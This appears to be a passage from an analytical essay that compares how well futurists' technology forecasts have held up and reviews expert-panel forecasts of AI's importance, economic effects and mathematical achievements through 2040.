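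The choice of scoring rule can greatly change a forecast's measured accuracy. Albright's panel found about 45 per cent of Kahn and Wiener's 100 innovations accurate, while Mullins found 12 successes among 32 forecasts from the same book, or 38 per cent. The two studies also selected different forecasts, so the effect of the rules alone could be larger or smaller than this gap. The effect is clearer in the State of AI Report, an annual review that grades its own one-year predictions. Of 69 made from 2018 to 2025, it counted 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. That is 48 per cent if partial hits score nothing and 57 per cent if they score half.

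The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided most of these problems by asking political experts precise questions with fixed answers and scoring the probabilities they gave. But most of the "long-term" forecasts in his 2005 results looked only three to five years ahead. Accuracy fell towards chance over that period, though by less than Muehlhauser had expected from the usual descriptions of the finding.

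### Karnofsky and Luu

Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century in history. Critics replied that people have always been bad at predicting the distant future. To test this, he paid the consultancy Arb Research to score predictions from the non-fiction of three science-fiction writers, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose them because they were famous for their stories, not for having been right. Nearly all the predictions were made at least 30 years ahead. In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Karnofsky reports that 44 per cent of Asimov's were correct, 47 per cent of Clarke's and 32 per cent of Heinlein's.

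Some of the forecasts were impressively accurate. In 1964 Asimov wrote that by 2014 only unmanned craft would have landed on Mars, and that people would read documents on their telephone screens. He also wrongly expected ground vehicles to hover a foot or two above the road. Karnofsky thought Heinlein's record was bad. He thought the group's record was mediocre, but not poor enough to justify ignoring long-range forecasts.

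The software engineer Dan Luu reached a much harsher verdict. He took futurists from a list on Wikipedia and scored their predictions as written. The best of those he could score, the business writer Patrick Dixon, got 10 per cent right. The inventor Ray Kurzweil got 7 per cent and the physicist Michio Kaku 3 per cent.

Part of the gap comes from how near misses are counted. Arb sorted predictions into right, wrong, and "ambiguous or near miss", and Karnofsky left the last group out of his percentages. Luu leaves out ambiguous predictions but counts near misses as wrong. Across the three writers, Arb found 171 predictions right, 218 wrong and 69 ambiguous or near misses. That is 44 per cent right without the last group and 37 per cent if all of it counts as wrong, so the treatment of near misses can explain at most seven points of the gap.

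They also disagree about what counts as a prediction. Arb gave credit for a statement that people "may well" make full use of computers' ability to foster creativity. Luu would not score it, because a statement that something may happen cannot turn out false. Even so, he accepts that the three novelists would beat his futurists under stricter rules, so much of the disagreement comes from assessing different people.

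Kurzweil is the only forecaster whom both Karnofsky and Luu assess, and both use the same volunteers' ratings of his 1999 predictions for 2019. Karnofsky notes that "false" ratings outnumbered "true" ones by almost three to one, and he places Kurzweil's overall record between "mediocre" and "fine". Luu averaged the ratings for each prediction and found that only three of 105 were plainly true, while 32 were plainly false. He adds that the predictions Kurzweil got right tended to be safe ones, such as the absence of a great economic collapse.

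Scoring forecasts involves judgement even when everyone uses the same rules. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer had a language model extract Asimov's predictions from a newspaper article and score them on Arb's scale. The model and Arb's human scorers agreed on seven of the ten predictions that both had found, and the model was generally harsher on the other three.

Karnofsky and Luu also ask different questions: Karnofsky asks whether thoughtful people can make surprising predictions that have a reasonable chance of being right, and Luu asks whether anyone should rely on such predictions. A hit rate of 40 per cent supports both Karnofsky's view that they can and Luu's view that no one should. Arb rated 62 of the clearly right or wrong predictions as difficult, and 25 of those were right, also 40 per cent. That is a good result if the predictions really were difficult, but the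 scorers judged their difficulty decades after they were made.

Karnofsky expects today's AI forecasts to be better than the novelists' because today's forecasters weigh evidence and state probabilities. Luu replies that a probability adds little if the forecaster has a shallow understanding of the subject. The people he found most accurate, including Microsoft's leaders in the 1990s, knew their industry in detail. However, he picked them from memory because they had been right, so his examples don't show how often experts are wrong.

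### Whether it would exist and whether it would matter

In a 2014 post, *Futurism's Track Record*, Muehlhauser wrote that futurists had been far better than educated opinion at judging what would become technically possible, but often too optimistic about when. He thought they had shown little ability to predict a technology's long-term social consequences, or which working inventions would sell. This was his impression from wide reading, not the result of a systematic count.

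Few studies have tested the second half of that claim. Kott and Perconti describe one by Lerner and colleagues (2015) that asked experts whether a technology had affected its industry as strongly as forecast, using grades such as weak, moderate and strong. That comes close to scoring importance, although it covers one industry at a time. Kott and Perconti also describe validation work by William Halal, which tested forecasts of adoption rather than importance. His forecasters predicted when a technology would reach 30 per cent adoption in industrial countries, and the dates they forecast ten years ahead were typically wrong by no more than about three years.

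Steven Schnaars's book *Megamistakes* looks at the commercial promise of new technologies. *Flawed Forecasts*, a 1989 review in The Christian Science Monitor, reports his estimate that only about 20 per cent of technology forecasts prove accurate. One of his cases, quoted in *quote dump for megamistakes*, is the fax machine. In 1968 Xerox and several rivals expected it to boom as the office copier had, and one executive predicted sales of 500,000 within a few years. The companies were right about the device and eventually about its market, but rapid growth took nearly twenty years. Schnaars set out to explain failures, so his 20 per cent may be too low for forecasts in general.

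The best available test is in Arb's data, which separates predictions about what technology could do from predictions about how it would interact with the economy or culture. Karnofsky's tables give results for all predictions and for technology alone, and the last column here subtracts the second from the first. The figures leave out ambiguous cases and near misses.

| Author | Right about technology | Right about its interaction with the economy or culture |
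|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 11 of 15 (73%) | 12 of 37 (32%) |
| Clarke | 85 of 167 (51%) | 44 of 110 (40%) |
| Heinlein | 14 of 34 (41%) | 5 of 26 (19%) |
| All three | 110 of 216 (51%) | 61 of 173 (35%) |

All three writers predicted technology more accurately than its effects, which fits Muehlhauser's impression. The evidence is modest, because Clarke made most of the predictions and those about society may have been bolder or harder to score. The scores also do not measure how well the writers forecast importance, because they record only whether an effect happened. A correct prediction that computers would change office work would get the same mark whether the change was small or enormous.

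### Do steady trends explain the record in computing?

Albright thinks the predictions about computers and communication succeeded because in 1967 the underlying technologies were already improving and getting cheaper at a steady, visible rate. Lower costs also let more people experiment with them, which helped to keep the trend going. Mullins's results fit this explanation, since forecasts that extended numerical trends did best. The contrast between information and physical technologies in Kott and Perconti's study also fits, at least in showing that the field matters.

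But Albright found the trend after he knew which field had done well. Other trends looked just as steady in the 1960s and then stopped. In *Future Shock* (1970), Alvin Toffler noted that the top speed of travel had doubled from 400 miles an hour in 1938 to 800 in 1958 and had since risen much further. Airliners today fly no faster than they did when he wrote. A 1980 United Nations study of agriculture also extended numerical trends, and only two of its ten forecasts succeeded.

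Forecasters can be right about a trend and wrong about its consequences, and computing is the clearest example. Kurzweil based his forecasts on the falling cost of computing, which did keep falling for decades, but most of his predictions for 2019 were wrong. In 1998, Dixon correctly saw that telephone lines were getting cheaper and predicted that homes would have many of them by 2005. People bought mobile phones and broadband instead.

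## How important do forecasters expect AI to be?

Few of the earlier forecasters quantified how much a technology would matter. Since 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has asked a panel of experts to do this for AI. In spring 2026, the experts thought the most likely outcome was that by 2040 AI would matter about as much as electricity.

### The Technological Richter Scale

The panel uses a scale from the statistician Nate Silver's book *On the Edge* (2024). Silver modelled it on earthquake magnitudes, so each level represents a much larger effect than the one below. The panelists' question, reproduced in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), covers only levels 5 to 10, since the lower levels are for inventions of little consequence.

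| Level | Description | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Technology of the month: a commercial success, important in its category | A leading brand of windscreen wipers |
| 6 | Technology of the year: disrupts its own field, with some effects beyond it | Video recorder |
| 7 | Technology of the decade: measurably affects daily life | Credit cards, social media |
| 8 | Technology of the century: disrupts society broadly | Electricity, cars |
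| 9 | Technology of the millennium: changes the course of history | Agriculture, the wheel, the Industrial Revolution |
| 10 | Epoch-defining event: alters the fate of the planet | The rise of humans |

Faster adoption does not place a technology higher on the scale. The video recorder spread much faster than the car but is two levels lower. The names of the levels suggest that a technology of the century arrives about a tenth as often as a technology of the decade. The examples fit this only loosely, since electricity and the car spread within the same few decades.

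### Who the forecasters are

Murphy and colleagues recruited 339 experts in computer science, economics, the AI industry and AI policy. They also recruited members of the public and superforecasters, people who had been among the most accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments. The panel answers a new survey every month, and experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three.

Fewer than one in ten of the roughly 4,000 experts on the recruitment lists took part. Murphy and colleagues weighted the answers to match the people they had set out to recruit, and the main results did not change. But weighting can only correct for recorded characteristics, so the forecasts would still be too high if people who expect a lot from AI were more willing to join.

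On most questions, panelists can win money for accuracy. The institute scores probability forecasts with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and panelists get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. For example, someone who believes an event has a 60 per cent chance can expect a score of 0.24 by forecasting 60 per cent, but 0.33 by forecasting 90 per cent.

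The Technological Richter Scale question is an exception because the institute told panelists it would never score their answers, calling the question "inherently subjective". It instead offered ten $200 prizes for the best written reasoning. Panelists therefore had no financial reason to be accurate on the question that most directly concerns how important AI will be.

### Forecasts for 2040

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the survey of 20 April to 11 May 2026. On average, experts gave AI a 35 per cent chance of reaching level 8 by 2040, a 24 per cent chance of reaching level 9 and an 11 per cent chance of reaching level 10, which leaves 30 per cent for levels 5 to 7. Superforecasters gave 34, 23 and 8.5 per cent to the top three levels. The public expected AI to be less important than either group did.

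The institute had asked the same question in summer 2025, so it could compare the answers of people who took part both times.

| Group | Average level, 2025 | Average level, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

Superforecasters' forecasts rose most and nearly matched the experts'. Superforecasters most often rated level 7 the most likely in 2025 and level 8 in 2026. The averages don't show that 15 per cent of participants raised their forecast by more than one level and 11 per cent lowered theirs by more than one.

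An average level also doesn't show how much the expected impact depends on the least likely outcomes. Suppose each level means ten times the impact of the one below, as the names suggest. If electricity's impact counts as 1, the experts' average forecast would be 0.35 × 1 + 0.24 × 10 + 0.11 × 100, or about 14, and four-fifths of it would come from the 11 per cent chance of level 10. If each level meant only three times the impact, the average would be about 2, and just under half of it would come from level 10. The panel's question does not define the difference in impact between levels, so experts who agree on the levels may disagree about the impact.

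Experts in the same survey also forecast the arrival of artificial general intelligence, defined as a commercial system that outperforms a top-tenth professional on at least 90 per cent of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and a 25 per cent chance that, if they did, they would do so by 2039. Together, these imply roughly a 20 per cent chance by 2039, well below the 35 per cent that experts gave to levels 9 and 10. The comparison is rough because it mixes medians with averages, but it suggests that some experts think AI could rival the Industrial Revolution without meeting this definition.

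### Forecasts of work, electricity and growth

The panel's other forecasts are of measurable quantities. In 2025 the median expert expected generative AI to assist 18 per cent of American work hours by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 10 per cent. The share rose from about 4 per cent in late 2024 to 6.3 per cent by mid-2026. If it keeps rising by the same number of points each year, it will be about 13 per cent at the end of 2030, and if it keeps growing by the same proportion, about 23 per cent. The experts' forecast is in the middle of that range. However, the survey had shown them an outdated starting figure of 2 per cent, so they were predicting a ninefold rise, whereas reaching 18 per cent from the 4 per cent share in late 2024 is a fourfold rise.

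The median expert also expected AI to use 7 per cent of American electricity by 2030 and 12 per cent by 2040, up from an estimated 1 per cent in 2024. The question included a published estimate that AI might reach about 10 per cent by 2030, which may have influenced the answers.

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed academic economists, AI company employees, AI policy researchers, superforecasters and the public about the whole economy. The median respondent in each group expected annual growth of 2.5 per cent. Typical official and private forecasts are 2.0 per cent for the medium run and 1.7 per cent for the long run.

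Respondents also forecast growth under three scenarios for what AI would be able to do by 2030. AI is a capable assistant in the "slow" scenario, an effective collaborator in the "moderate" one, and better than people at most mental and physical tasks in the "rapid" one. The average economist gave a 61 per cent chance to moderate or rapid progress. In the rapid scenario, economists expected growth of 3.5 per cent, and they expected the share of adults who work or are looking for work to fall from 62 to 55 per cent by 2050. Across the expert groups, respondents attributed about half of that fall, or around 10 million jobs, to AI.

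Twenty years of growth at 3.5 per cent instead of 2.5 would leave an economy about 21 per cent larger. That is four times Fogel's highest estimate of the gain from the railways, but Karger and colleagues note that the United States grew at similar rates after the Second World War. Growth of 3.5 per cent is hard to reconcile with the panel's 35 per cent chance that AI will rival agriculture or the Industrial Revolution. The two surveys questioned different people, however, and the panel's scale includes social changes that economic output doesn't measure. Some panelists may also have chosen a high level without working out what it would mean for growth.

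### Scoring the forecasts on mathematics

The Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000, and only one had been solved by 2025. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), which reports the panel's survey of August and September that year, includes a question on whether AI would solve or substantially help to solve another. The experts gave about a 20 per cent chance by 2030, according to AIGazine's *LEAP Experts Forecast 18% of Work Hours AI-Assisted by 2030*, and 60 per cent by 2040. On the forecasting site Metaculus, users gave a 38 per cent chance in November 2025 on isinlor's (2020) *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?*, but the question was about who would solve the next problem, not when.

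On 8 September 2026, about a year after the panel's survey, OpenAI announced that 10,000 AI agents working under its mathematicians had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. In November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, with Anthropic's model Claude. Volunteers certified the 17-million-line computer-checkable proof within a day (Linford, 2026, *Open checking certifies a Riemann proof made with Claude*).

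A forecast of 20 per cent for an event that happened has a Brier score of 0.64, much worse than the 0.25 for a forecast of 50 per cent. One event cannot prove the experts badly calibrated, because events with a 20 per cent chance should happen one time in five. But if that chance had been spread evenly over the period, the chance of the event happening in the first year would have been only about 4 per cent. Under the panel's rules, the question is not formally settled until the Clay institute reports a solution.

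In spring 2026 the median expert predicted that, by the end of the year, the best AI model would have an 80 per cent success rate on software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, but before it closed the evaluation group METR had measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Experts and superforecasters had also underestimated progress on three older tests of AI models, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

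### Why capability and impact can diverge

These misses don't show that the panel has underestimated AI's effect on society, because the forecasts that can be scored early are an unrepresentative sample. A question about whether something will happen by 2030 can be settled early only if it happens, so most questions of this kind settled in the first years will be ones where progress came sooner than expected. Nobody can yet score the panel's 2030 forecasts for work hours or electricity.

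Forecasts of economic impact also depend only partly on forecasts of capability. A person's overall growth forecast is the average of their forecasts for each scenario, weighted by how likely they think each one is. Suppose two economists both expect growth of 3.5 per cent if progress is rapid and 2.2 per cent otherwise, but one puts the chance of rapid progress at 20 per cent and the other at 40. Their overall forecasts are 2.46 and 2.72 per cent. If both instead put the chance at 30 per cent and still expect 2.2 per cent otherwise, but one expects rapid progress to bring growth of 2.5 per cent and the other 6 per cent, their overall forecasts are 2.29 and 3.34 per cent, about four times as far apart.

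These numbers are invented, but Karger and colleagues found that disagreement among experts about the long-run economy was mostly of the second kind. Learning that AI is progressing faster than expected would therefore resolve only the smaller part of the disagreement. It should still raise forecasts somewhat, because economists expect more growth in the rapid scenario.

The superforecaster interviewed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* compares AI to a battery that is charging quickly but will discharge more slowly. He used the comparison to explain his low forecast for driverless taxis, which need approval from one city and regulator after another.

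### The case that institutions set the pace

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they think the speed at which people and organisations change will determine how soon society as a whole feels the effects. They reject both the view that superintelligence would remove this limit and the view that existing institutions should stay as they are.

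Their main example is medicine, where AI may speed up the discovery of drugs but clinical trials take years. Murphy and colleagues told their panelists that drugs approved between 2011 and 2020 took an average of 10.5 years from the start of human trials to approval. At that speed, a drug would have to enter trials by mid-2030 to reach patients by the end of 2040, however good AI becomes after that. A quarter of the expert panelists expected most 2040 revenue from newly approved American drugs to come from ones that AI had helped discover, while another quarter expected less than a tenth.

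Kapoor and colleagues also see a growing gap between tasks whose results are easy to check and open-ended ones. A proof that a computer can verify is an extreme example of an easily checked result. When they had AI agents do open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. The Millennium Prize results may therefore be a poor guide to AI's progress in managing a hospital or redesigning a factory.

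Their argument is weaker if AI can remove some of the obstacles itself, for example by replacing part of a drug trial with simulation. Kapoor and colleagues want researchers to investigate this, and the evidence could overturn their claim about speed. Their position is also compatible with the outcome the panel considers most likely. Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes even electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, and the scale puts electricity at level 8. Their argument mainly challenges the idea that AI will reach level 9 or 10 by 2040. Narayanan also co-wrote the panel's founding paper, so the panel and the essay do not represent opposing groups.

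### What would settle a scale forecast in 2040?

The scale has no measurable criteria, so somebody would have to judge AI's level. The panelists are the obvious choice, but 2040 may be too early to judge, because ChatGPT will be only 18 years old. Electric power was about that age in 1899, when it still drove very little factory machinery, and a panel voting that year might well have put it at level 6 or 7.

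Asking people to forecast a future vote has already caused another problem for the panel. One question asked what percentage of panelists would choose "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" at the end of 2030 as the best description of AI progress. The institute initially reported the average answer for "rapid", 23 per cent, as the chance of rapid progress. The blogger titotal pointed out in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* that an expected share of the vote is not a probability. A forecaster who is certain that progress will fall on the border between moderate and rapid might expect half the panel to choose each. Someone who thinks clearly moderate and clearly rapid progress are equally likely would give the same answer. The institute corrected the wording, including in its summary, *Introducing LEAP*, but said the main findings still stood.

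The scale question also leaves room for dispute because it doesn't explain how to combine benefits and harms into AI's "net impact". A technology that did enormous good and enormous harm could therefore rank very high or very low. This matters because the panel expects both benefits and harms. In the 2026 survey, 58 per cent of experts thought AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years would be positive, but 68 per cent thought it would make people worse at forming meaningful relationships.

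The institute could set conditions in advance, for example that AI reaches level 8 if it assists half of all work hours, or level 9 if economic growth doubles for a decade. Anyone could then check the forecasts in 2040. But forecasts of work hours and growth would leave out much of the social change the scale is meant to capture.
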